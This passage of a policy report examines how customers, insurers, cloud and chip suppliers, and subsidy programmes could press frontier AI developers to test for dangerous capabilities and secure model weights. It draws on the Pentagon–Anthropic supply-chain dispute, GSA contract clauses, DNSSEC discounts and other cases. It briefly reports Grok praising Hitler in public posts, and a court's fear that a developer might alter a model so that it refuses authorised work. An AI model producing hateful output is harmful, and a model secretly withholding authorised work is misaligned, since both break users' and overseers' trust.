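Buyers can force a supplier to change only if it stands to lose much of its business at once. That requires concentrated buying power, though no single buyer has to be large. Few of the 200 brands in Bangladesh could have made a factory install fire doors if it could sell to the others instead, but their shared rule on expulsion made them act somewhat like a single customer.

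Suppliers also have to depend on the buyer, with few other places to sell what they make. The sub-assembly plants were in this position and complied more often. A buyer that depends on its suppliers has less power than its budget would suggest. The Defense Department, for example, wants more small companies to bid for its work, so excluding those that can't afford an audit would hurt the department as well as the companies.

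The practice must be checkable at a reasonable cost. An engineer can see whether a factory has fire doors, and anyone can check a month later that they are still there. It is much harder to establish how a company handles passwords or overtime on an ordinary day, and certificates have misled buyers most in these areas. Surprise visits, tests that vary and published results make faking harder, but they require enough competent assessors, which the defence programme didn't have.

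Finally, the threat to leave must be credible. Threats are most credible when the buyer loses little by carrying them out. Ending a $1 million contract disrupts the buyer's production, so suppliers may well ignore the threat. A card network, by contrast, can fine a merchant $25,000 a month and keep processing its payments. After eight months the fines reach $200,000, the whole cost of certification in the earlier example, and the merchant has no reason to doubt that they will continue.

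Buyers that threaten to drop suppliers for breaking the rules may need someone to make them follow through, because each is tempted to keep ordering from a cheap supplier that breaks them. For this reason, the Bangladesh Accord let unions take brands to arbitration. In 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle a case in which unions accused it of failing to get its suppliers' factories repaired on time.

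## Which customers, insurers and hosts can press frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers sell to governments, businesses and individuals, and they buy insurance, computing power and chips. Any of these customers or suppliers could refuse to deal with a developer that skips a safety practice, as carmakers and clothing brands threatened to do with their suppliers. Most of those that make demands today want reliable answers and protection for their own data, and few ask whether a model could help start a pandemic. The US Defense Department went furthest in using its buying power against a developer, but its aim was to get restrictions removed.

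### Federal purchasing rules

The US General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can buy from. In 2026 it wrote a standard clause for purchases of large language models. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use suppliers' systems "for any lawful Government purpose" and overridden the suppliers' safety policies. A developer that banned certain uses could have lost the power to enforce the ban against federal agencies.

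GSA softened its proposed AI clause after the industry objected. The June draft let the government use a model only for the purposes set out in the contract, and it didn't require suppliers to disclose their source code or model weights (Crowell, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had major complaints.

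The final clause took effect on 19 October. Most of it concerns government data, but two provisions could apply to severe risks. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a supplier must tell the government within seven days about any change that materially weakens a model's guardrails. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else it chooses, and can suspend use of the model at any time. The clause therefore allows an agency to test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't require it to.

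Officials can use the same freedom to press for other things. A policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that the clause leaves an official some room to "force the hand of a vendor" for political reasons (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The clause also still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

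The White House budget office had already told agencies in December 2025 to buy only models that meet its standard of neutrality. Hickok (2026) objects in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that suppliers can evaluate themselves. Crowell points out in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the guidance also exempts national security systems and free open-source models. Because the guidance is concerned with bias, it doesn't require suppliers to show how a model performs on biology or hacking.

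Federal agencies meet some of the conditions for effective pressure. A single contract clause can set the same requirement for many agencies, and they can easily switch between several developers. But developers don't depend much on these agencies. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1 a year. If an agency cancels such a deal, the developer loses almost no revenue, though it may lose the full-price contract it hoped to win later.

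### Security approval for government data

Before agencies put their data on a cloud service, they normally require approval under FedRAMP, the government's security programme for such services. FedRAMP offered AI products a faster route to approval if they had the features that large organisations need, kept customers' data separate and were in demand among agencies. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on its list. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and the company's developer platform had reached the programme's moderate level. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered through large cloud services, had also reached the high level, which has more than 400 controls.

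Developers evidently do this work to win sales. Some of it also protects model weights, because a copy of the weights on an approved server gets the same access controls and monitoring as the government's data. But the approval covers only a particular service, so a thief could instead target another copy that the developer keeps on a research cluster. The Defense Department's rules for its contractors likewise protect the department's information but don't cover most of a developer's research. The department suspended outside audits under those rules in July 2026.

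Public buyers in Europe are more scattered. In March 2025, the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for public purchases of AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The clauses are voluntary and cover risk management, data quality, human oversight and security. They apply to the system an authority buys, such as software for screening benefit claims, so an official checking that software has little reason to ask how the underlying AI model could help a terrorist.

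A European ministry can leave an American developer fairly easily, by switching to the French company Mistral or running an open-weight model itself. But it is too small a customer for the threat of leaving to matter. If many governments bought together, the threat would matter, but they would first have to agree on what to demand.

### The Defense Department and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Defense Department chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop military uses of AI (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, and its model Claude also ran inside Maven, a Palantir software system that the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

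Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the dispute began, based on the appeals court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still banned two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

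The next day, Hegseth publicly directed the department to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label rested on powers the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). The department formally notified the company on 4 March, then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The department gave its own staff up to 180 days to remove Claude.

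The ban on contractors greatly increased the pressure on Anthropic. The company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, possibly several times the value of the contract in dispute. Supply-chain pressure had helped spread quality certificates, but here it worked against a developer's restrictions.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In its petition to the federal appeals court in Washington, Anthropic (2026) called the department's actions "a pretextual form of retaliation". The rulings so far conflict:

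| Date in 2026 | Court | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the ban while the case continues |
| 27 August | District court, California | Strikes down the label under one law as unlawful retaliation |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upholds the label under the other law, by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Appeals court, Washington | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

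In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon may still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), but Lin prohibited it from using other powers to punish the company for its refusal.

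The court majority in Washington reasoned that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This fear arises because a buyer can't easily check how a model will behave in a situation that nobody has tried, so it may distrust a supplier that has openly reserved the right to refuse work.

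Anthropic has requested a rehearing, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court does, the September ruling leaves the department's ban in force.

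Meanwhile the department carried out its threat. In May it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for AI on classified networks, according to GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. In September Emil Michael, who runs the department's research, said about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude. He also called relying on a single model a mistake, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

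The department had stopped using Claude by early October, about a month after the 180 days ran out. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that relays a BBC story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. Replacing the supplier took seven months, which is a long time for a military at war but short enough to make the next such threat believable.

Anthropic had many other customers, so it could refuse to change its terms under the department's pressure. The department had other suppliers and moved the work to Anthropic's rivals. The court's records list a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of two rivals, OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity.

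OpenAI said its own agreement kept some limits on use, allowing all lawful uses but ruling out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Still, Anthropic's dispute with the government gave every developer a new reason to hesitate before adopting a restriction the government might dislike. In the formula *b* > *c* + *L*, the lost business *L* now has to include contracts that a powerful customer deliberately cancels and those it orders others to cancel.

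The department has no obvious reason to oppose evaluations and weight security, unlike limits on use, and it could use the same power to require them. With eight suppliers to choose from, it could require each to pass a test for dangerous capabilities, or meet a given security level, before getting access to classified networks. Few suppliers would now doubt that it was willing to exclude them.

### Certificates for business customers

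Before a company uses an AI model, it usually sends the developer a security questionnaire about who can see its data, how long the developer keeps it, whether the developer trains on it and what happens after a breach. Answering thousands of these separately is tedious, so developers get certificates that many customers accept. Certificates also help the customers, since one that provides 0.1% of a developer's revenue can't demand much alone but has more leverage when a thousand customers want the same certificate.

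Three certificates or reports matter most for AI:

| Standard | What the assessor examines | Does it cover severe misuse? | Examples of holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SOC 2 | Whether the company's security controls meet set criteria, either on one date (Type I) or over several months (Type II) | No | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing AI risks, with assigned roles, impact assessments and regular reviews | Only if the company includes it among its own risks | Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon for some of their AI services |
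| AIUC-1 | Whether an AI agent leaks data, makes things up, gives harmful answers or yields to attacks | Partly, through requirements on cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse | The voice-AI company ElevenLabs |

SOC 2 is the most useful of the three for weight security, but it has a serious gap because the company chooses which systems the accountant examines. A report on the service that customers use can be clean even if researchers elsewhere in the company copy weights onto their laptops. To close the gap, a customer would have to ask for a report covering every system that stores the weights, which is a fairly simple request.

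Like the older ISO standards for quality and the environment, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages its work and leaves the results to the company. A developer could be certified without ever having tested a model's knowledge of pathogens. Anthropic, which was certified in January 2025, does run such tests, but a customer couldn't learn that from the certificate.

The AIUC-1 standard comes closest to evaluating dangerous capabilities. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, introduced it in 2025 and requires new technical tests at least every three months, which makes it harder for a company to pass once and then let its safeguards lapse. But the standard applies to agents, finished products that often run on another company's model. A bank's customer-service agent may refuse to discuss nerve agents because the bank's supplier added a filter, while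 the underlying model remains just as capable. The standard would affect frontier developers only if agent suppliers passed its demands on to them, as certified factories did with their own suppliers.

Business customers as a group have enough money to influence any developer, and some are large enough on their own. In mid-2025, press reports attributed roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue to two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both could send their users to other models, so a threat to leave would have been credible. But they wanted good code at a low price. The certificates business customers ask for will keep reflecting what they want for themselves unless somebody gives them a reason to care about harm to other people.

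### Insurers

An insurer that pays for disasters has a reason to ask about the risks in advance. Insurers in the United States have long inspected factory boilers and helped set fire standards for buildings. They could also encourage safety in AI by charging developers less if they test their models and secure the weights.

So far, many insurers have preferred to avoid AI risk. Older liability policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, so an insurer may have to pay for losses it never priced. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made new exclusions for generative AI available. AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to use their own exclusions. An exclusion encourages testing only if another insurer then offers cover on the condition that the developer tests.

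Some insurers sell new kinds of cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began to offer policies through the Lloyd's market in London. If a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, such a policy can pay for the resulting losses. The company behind AIUC-1 sells insurance for agents that pass its tests. These insurers look at test results before setting their terms, but the tests mostly measure whether a product works as promised.

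Frontier developers' insurance cover is small compared with the claims they can face. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case.

Insurance premiums probably can't influence developers much at this scale. Suppose a developer has $300 million of cover, and thorough evaluations reduce the yearly chance of a full payout from 2% to 1%. The insurer's expected cost falls by $3 million a year, which is about the most it could take off the premium. That discount might pay for a small team of biologists and security researchers, but it would not persuade a company with billions in revenue to delay a release by a month.

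The limit on cover also makes the insurer's interest differ from the public's. The insurer pays $300 million whether a disaster does $300 million or $300 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to care about the worst cases in particular.

Insurers can threaten to leave more credibly than anyone else, since several are already leaving. But developers don't depend on them enough, because a developer that can't find cover can set aside its investors' money instead, as the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI and Anthropic were considering. An insurer's refusal would have much force only if a law or contract made insurance compulsory.

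Security is again somewhat easier to demand than evaluations. Cyber insurers already require measures such as multifactor authentication, because stolen passwords have cost them a lot of money and they can check whether a client uses these measures. A developer that insured its model weights against theft could face similar conditions. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted pandemics, so insurers can't use past losses to work out what an evaluation is worth.

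### Cloud and chip suppliers

Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which only a few companies supply. Nvidia designs most of them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own much of the computing power that other developers rent. A host runs the data centers, sees how much computing a developer uses, and can switch the machines off. Hosts are few and developers depend on them, so by those two measures a host has more leverage than any of a developer's customers.

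Cloud hosts lack a credible reason to cut off AI developers because they have invested heavily in the developers they supply. Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by the end of 2024. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. A month earlier, OpenAI had promised Microsoft $250 billion in purchases, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI at the time. If Microsoft cut off OpenAI over poor security, it would lose those sales and reduce the value of its stake in OpenAI.

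Several hosts also compete with the developers they host. Google owns part of Anthropic and rents computing power to it, but also trains a competing model, Gemini. If Google insisted that Anthropic delay a model for more testing, Anthropic would reasonably suspect a commercial motive, and competition authorities might too. A demand for better server security would arouse much less suspicion, because it needn't delay a product.

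Hosts have enforced rules against customers before. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for a unit of the Israeli military that had used them to store Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. These customers were worth far less to their hosts than a frontier developer is, but the Microsoft case shows that a host can withdraw some services without dropping the customer.

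Smaller penalties would be more believable than expulsion, as the card networks' monthly fines were. A host could charge developers more for servers that hold poorly protected weights, or move those developers further back in the queue for new chips. It could also build the protection into what it sells. Recent Nvidia chips can keep a model encrypted while it runs, so that someone who gets into the server can't read the weights. If a host made this standard, all the developers on its machines would get it at the same time, and none would have to wait for its rivals to adopt it.

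Nvidia's influence is limited because Google trains on chips it designs itself. A chip supplier also knows little about how buyers use its chips after delivery. It could refuse to sell to developers that skip evaluations, but it would have to rely on someone else to find out which ones do.

### Whether safety wins or loses sales

If customers valued safety highly, a developer with a poor record would lose business even without an organised boycott. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed, and little of it concerns catastrophic risk.

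The dispute with the Defense Department brought Anthropic a burst of publicity, and at the end of February 2026 Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. People had evidently noticed the company's stand, and some switched because of it. But the ranking covers only a few days of downloads and doesn't show how many people went on to pay. The dispute was also about surveillance and weapons, which are much easier to picture than a missing biology test.

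xAI provides evidence in the other direction. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The Defense Department announced its award to xAI about a week later. The incident did reportedly cost xAI a place in GSA's first round of cheap deals for civilian agencies that August, but the company got its deal in September. A notorious failure had delayed one sale by several weeks. By September 2026, Michael was praising Grok's speed to reporters.

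Concerns about data have had a more lasting effect. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's products from government devices on security grounds. Both governments worried about who might read their officials' data, and they could easily do without the app because others were available.

Performance seems to matter most to business customers. The investment firm Menlo Ventures reported in mid-2025 that only 11% of the teams it surveyed had switched supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one. Those that switched mostly wanted better results. Anthropic had the largest share of business use in the survey, at 32%, but its models were also strong at coding, so we can't tell how much of its success came from its reputation for caution. Menlo also owns a stake in Anthropic, which may have biased the survey in the company's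 favor.

A good safety record may still help a developer get through a cautious customer's approval process, but it gives the developer an advantage over a careless rival only while the rival can't show the same certificates. Most large developers can obtain the certificates that customers ask for, whatever they do about dangerous capabilities.

### Why weight security has better levers than evaluations

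Existing customers and suppliers can do more for weight security, mainly because part of it serves their own interests. An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to read customers' prompts and files. Customers already pay auditors to check access controls, and could widen the scope of the audit report to cover the weights. Hosts can better protect several developers' models at once by improving security on their own machines.

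A dangerous-capability evaluation offers the customer nothing comparable. The customer also can't judge whether the testing was thorough, because a weak test can make a dangerous model score as well as a safe one. Governments are the exception, because they are responsible for public safety and some have specialists who can run the tests themselves. But they would have to ask for the results in their contracts, which GSA's clause allows but doesn't require.

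This advantage for security probably ends around SL3, as does a developer's own commercial motive. Customers also fear criminal gangs and disloyal staff, but they would gain little from paying for protection against a determined state.

Even below that level, a model's weights are only as secure as the developer's least secure copy. Since late 2025, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all offered Claude to their cloud customers. If two of these companies protected Claude's weights perfectly, a thief could still try to steal them from the third or from Anthropic's own machines.

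## What subsidies have achieved for safety and security elsewhere

Customers rarely demand a practice that mainly protects other people, so a government or charity may have to cover some of its direct cost, *c*. Because paying every company for ever is expensive, the payer usually hopes that the first recipients will lead other companies to adopt the practice, or that companies will keep it up after the payments end. Subsidy programmes for hospital records, internet addresses and website encryption have tested whether either happens.

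### Who should get free security

*Subsidized Security and Stability of Equilibrium Solutions in an N-Player Game* (Zhuang and Bier, 2005) examines which companies should get free security when companies can infect one another, as with a computer virus. In the model, security protects a company from direct attacks but not from infections spread by companies that lack it.

One of their examples has 2,000 companies. Attackers hit each unprotected company at a rate of 1% a year, and each attack has a 1% chance of spreading to any other given company. A victim loses 1,000. Security costs 10, paid once. A company with *n* unprotected neighbours therefore faces infection at a yearly rate *x* of 0.0001 × *n*. If it discounts future losses at a yearly rate *r*, security is worth

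1,000 × [(*x* + 0.01)/(*x* + 0.01 + *r*) − *x*/(*x* + *r*)]

The first fraction is a company's expected loss without security, and the second is its expected loss with it. If *r* is 5%, security is worth 7.7 to a company when no other company has it, 21 when half of them do and 167 when all of them do. Security is therefore a strategic complement, but if it costs 10, no company will buy it first, because it is worth only 7.7 to the first buyer. Each company then expects to lose 808, although all of them could be safe if each paid 10.

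With these numbers, 313 companies must have security before the next one will buy it. A payer that gives security to 313 companies therefore protects all 2,000, because the other 1,687 then buy their own, while giving it to only 312 protects just those 312.

Only the number of subsidy recipients matters here, because the companies are identical. Real companies differ. A very impatient company is hard to persuade because it cares little about an attack that may be years away. A very patient one is also hard to persuade, because it expects its neighbours to infect it eventually, so its own security would only postpone the loss.

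Zhuang and Bier's cascade example has the same structure as Heal and Kunreuther's ten agents. Take a group of six. Company 6 buys security once one other company has it, company 5 once two others have it, and so on down to company 2, which waits for all five others. Company 1 never buys it. The outcome depends on who gets it free:

| Company that gets free security | Companies that then buy it, in order | Total protected |
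| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 5, 4, 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 6, 5 | 3 |
| 6 | None | 1 |

(The draft report ends this example by putting the total at *i* when company *i* gets free security. That is backwards. The steps of the example give *N* − *i* + 1 for a group of *N*, as in the table.)

Zhuang and Bier therefore recommend subsidizing the companies least likely to follow unaided. They also argue that whether any other company follows depends only on the number of subsidies, while how far the cascade goes depends on which companies receive them. The claim about number has a small exception, because if only company 6 gets free security, no other company follows. Company 6 was the only one ready to follow a single adopter.

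This advice is awkward for funders because willing companies apply first and make better showcases, while reluctant ones look undeserving. Like Heal and Kunreuther's agent 10, company 1 may also need lasting support, because it wouldn't renew its security at its own expense.

The model also assumes that attackers don't change targets when a company protects itself. *Who Should Pay the Cost*, a later paper on government subsidies, models a strategic attacker. That would better describe a thief choosing between AI developers.

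### Payments for hospital records

In 2009 only about one American hospital in ten had even a basic electronic patient record system. Hospitals paid for these systems themselves, but part of the benefit went to insurers and to other doctors who treated the same patients. That year the HITECH Act offered money to hospitals and doctors that adopted certified systems and showed that they were using them. The programme was worth $27 billion, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA (2017)), and acute care hospitals received $21 billion of it.

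Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha made use of a restriction in the law. Only short-term acute care hospitals qualified, so other kinds of hospital could serve as a comparison. Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* gives the sample as 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, which the researchers followed from 2008 to 2015. The University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) reports how fast the share with electronic records grew:

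| | Yearly growth before the payments | Yearly growth after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

If eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as the others did, the payments added 7.8 percentage points a year. Over five years that comes to 39 points, or about 1,660 hospitals. Dividing the $21 billion by that number gives nearly $13 million for each additional adopter. That is more than the average of about $5 million per eligible hospital because much of the money went to hospitals that would have adopted by 2015 anyway.

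This is good evidence that the subsidies worked, though the size of their effect is less certain. Psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals have different needs from general hospitals, and might have responded less to better software even if no hospital had been subsidized.

The payments did much less for data exchange. In 2015 fewer than a third of American hospitals could electronically find, send, receive and integrate records from outside providers. Early rules required little of this, and hospitals had a commercial reason to avoid it, since patients can switch providers more easily when their records are easy to transfer. In 2016 Congress banned the deliberate blocking of records and allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation for software companies.

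The certificates were not always reliable either. In 2017 the software company eClinicalWorks paid $155 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had cheated on certification. Its software was supposed to look up any drug code, but according to the department, the company had put in only the 16 codes that the test used.

After publishing the study, Jha wrote that the hard part now was using the records to improve care, as Fierce Healthcare reported. In Medical Xpress' *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein conceded that the programme "may not feel like money well spent right now", but expected it to look better in a decade.

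### Discounts for signing internet addresses

The Domain Name System turns a name, such as a bank's web address, into the number that computers use to reach it. An attacker who forges that number can send the bank's customers to a copy of its site. DNSSEC prevents this if someone digitally signs the bank's address records and the customer's internet provider checks the signature. Neither step is useful without the other, so early adopters gain little, as with signed internet routes.

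Each country's domain has a registry, which keeps the master list of names, and many registrars, which sell the names and usually manage them for the owners. Sweden's registry started signing in 2005 and tried several ways to get others to sign. Eklund Löwinder and Wallström (2013), in *Long term strategy for a successful deployment of DNSSEC*, recall offering 100 free hours with top consultants to the company that managed government agencies' addresses, which "didn't work very well". A Swedish government agency then paid grants to 86 of the country's 290 municipalities. The registry eventually went back to paying registrars for every signed name, which Eklund Löwinder and Wallström judged the best way forward.

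The sums were small. Sweden offered 10 kronor (about $1.10) a year per correctly signed name, according to APNIC's *Why DNSSEC deployment remains so low* (2017). The Dutch registry, SIDN, paid €0.20, as its slides for the German internet association eco show. van Rijswijk-Deij (2018), in *DNSSEC Operational Practices*, compared these two countries' domains with three that offered no such discount, as of July 2017:

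| Domain | Discount | Share signed | Names with large operators | Names with small operators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .nl (Netherlands) | Yes | 52% | 63% | 9% |
| .se (Sweden) | Yes | 51% | 63% | 5% |
| .com | No | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| .net | No | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| .org | No | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The behaviour of individual companies suggests that the discounts had an effect, although countries differ in many other ways and both registries had also promoted DNSSEC for years. The Swedish registrar Loopia and the Dutch registrar KPN signed names in every top-level domain they sold. Nobody can check a signature until the registrar sends a record to the registry. APNIC reports that Loopia sent these records only for .se names and KPN only for .nl names.

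The payment per name also explains the gap between large and small operators. At €0.20 a name, a company with 300,000 names gets €60,000 a year, enough to pay for some engineering, while a company with 500 names gets €100.

SIDN had hoped for a cascade. Some large registrars were already interested in DNSSEC as a way to stand out, so SIDN decided to win over a few of them to entice the rest. In Zhuang and Bier's terms, it started with company 6. The large registrars signed their domain names, but most of the small ones didn't follow. The plan still covered half the country's domain names because a few companies manage most of them, but that was the direct effect of paying those companies rather than a sign of tipping.

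### Signatures that count for the discount

Van Rijswijk-Deij and three colleagues also checked how well operators had done the signing. Large operators mostly chose keys of an acceptable length, which takes one setting at installation. But the usual key was short enough that it should be replaced every 90 days under American government guidelines. Large operators failed to follow the replacement guidelines for 92% of their signed .nl names and 94% of their .se names. Small operators, which earned almost nothing from the discount, failed for 61% and 57%. In most of these cases, nobody had replaced the key during the study, which ran for 18 months in the Netherlands and 14 in Sweden.

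Replacing keys is fiddly, and a mistake can make a customer's website unreachable. The discount didn't require key replacement, so a large operator that signed everything and then left the keys unchanged got the same discount at less risk.

This is milder than symbolic adoption, since an old signature still stops most forgers. It also seems to have improved. The Swedish Internet Foundation's *Mapping the DNSSEC Quality of DNSSEC Secured .se Domains*, by Thomas Ido, examined 100,000 signed names in 2023 and found that 99.4% had correct signatures. About 98% of the keys of the most common type had the longer recommended length, so replacing them is less urgent. The study didn't report how often operators replaced their keys.

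Registries got better work from registrars when they measured its quality. SIDN deducted money for DNSSEC signing errors and told registrars which names had them. The share of signed names with errors fell from 0.48% in late 2012 to 0.21% in early 2014, according to SIDN Labs' *XXL detection of DNSSEC validation errors*.

The discounts covered only half of the system, because internet providers received nothing for checking signatures. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) reported that only one in five Dutch providers supported DNSSEC that year and that the country's banks had almost completely ignored it. KPN later switched on checking for all its customers, which covered 30% to 40% of Dutch internet users at once. In Sweden, by contrast, all the large providers were checking signatures by 2013, helped by a group in which they met regularly with the registry and registrars.

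### Free certificates for websites

A website needs a certificate confirming that it controls its domain name before a browser will encrypt traffic to it. Until 2015 most owners had to buy one, install it by hand and remember to renew it. Many owners of small sites didn't bother, so someone on the same wireless network could read what visitors typed.

In late 2015 a non-profit organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), launched Let's Encrypt, which issues certificates free and automatically. The site owner installs a small program, which proves that the owner controls the site, for example by putting a certain file at a certain address. Let's Encrypt then issues a certificate, originally valid for 90 days, which the program renews automatically. Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Let's Encrypt* that automation also reduces mistakes in setting up encryption, and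 that large hosting companies have built the process into their own platforms, so owners who use those hosts may never have to think about certificates.

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names, and it planned to spend only about $3.6 million that year. In its annual report, ISRG (2019) said that over 80% of page loads worldwide were encrypted, up from 39% four years earlier.

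Let's Encrypt was not the only cause of the increase. A disproportionate share of page loads goes to large companies such as Google and Facebook, which could easily afford certificates. Browsers also began to penalise sites without encryption. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages.

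About half of page loads were already encrypted by January 2017, when Google's first warnings appeared. The share had grown by roughly 0.8 percentage points a month before then and grew by 0.9 afterwards, so the warnings evidently didn't start the growth. They may have sustained it by persuading site owners who would have ignored even a free certificate. Google may also have contributed to the earlier growth, because it announced the warnings months in advance and had slightly favoured encrypted sites in its search results since 2014.

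The free service probably also made the warnings easier to introduce. Scaring visitors away from a small charity's website would have looked harsh if the charity had to pay to remove the warning.

### Paying for results, equipment or a free service

The registries paid for a result, HITECH paid mainly for equipment, and ISRG supplied a service. Paying for a result works well when the payer can check it easily. A registry can automatically test millions of signatures, and it pays nothing to companies that fail. SIDN has since extended the method to security.txt, a file that tells researchers where to report a website's flaws. In the incentive's first year, the share of .nl websites with a valid file rose from 2.8% to 12.9%, according to SIDN's *Annual Report 2025*. But recipients have to fund the work before they are paid, and the payment gives them no reason to do anything that the payer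 doesn't measure.

Paying for equipment helps companies that can't afford to start, and it suits practices whose results are hard to see. Free computing power for AI developers would be one example. The risk is that the equipment goes unused or benefits only its owner. HITECH made unused equipment less likely by asking hospitals to show that they used their record systems. It did less to get hospitals to share records, so the records stayed inside the hospitals that made them.

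A free service avoids the bias towards large companies. A small operator gains almost nothing from a discount of €0.20 per name, but a free certificate is most valuable to the sites least able to afford one. Offering a service free can also make targeting unnecessary. Zhuang and Bier consider a payer that develops a security tool once and can then give it to any number of companies at no extra cost. If the tool is cheap enough to develop, the payer should give it to everyone. Certificates are close to this case because issuing one more costs almost nothing.

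A program can get a certificate because the steps are the same for a bakery as for a bank. Few practices are that uniform. The Swedish consultants were also free, but they gave advice and their clients still had to do the work, which may be why the free hours achieved so little.

### What lasted, and where penalties helped

Norway is the clearest test of what happens when payments stop. Its registry, Norid, introduced DNSSEC in late 2014 and gave registrars a 10% discount on names that stayed signed for a year. It also paid for training and let registrars sign names without asking the owners. Within months, registrars had signed 54% of Norwegian names. The regular discount lasted two years, and Norid (2017) announced a final payment of 3 kroner per name for that December.

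In July 2026, more than eight years after that payment, over half of Norwegian domain names were still signed. The practice lasted because most of the cost came at the start. Once a registrar has automated signing, switching it off takes work and saves little. A practice with high running costs, such as keeping most of a company's researchers away from model weights, would be much less likely to outlast a subsidy.

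But signing didn't spread to the companies that had stayed out. Ten registrars accounted for 98.4% of Norway's signed names in September 2018, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*. Among the ten largest registrars in 2026, Norid lists three that had signed between 84% and 92% of their names, one that had signed 44%, and six that had signed less than 4%. The Netherlands has never stopped paying, so its share of just over 60% doesn't show whether Dutch registrars would keep signing without payment.

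Hospitals also kept their electronic records. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, stopped its incentive payments to most hospitals around 2016, and 96% of general hospitals had a certified system by 2021. But from 2015, hospitals in the Medicare part of the subsidy programme also lost money if they didn't meet the requirements, according to AJMC. Hospitals knew this years in advance, so we can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the penalties. About three-quarters had at least a basic system by 2014, before any penalty took effect, but small and rural hospitals were behind.

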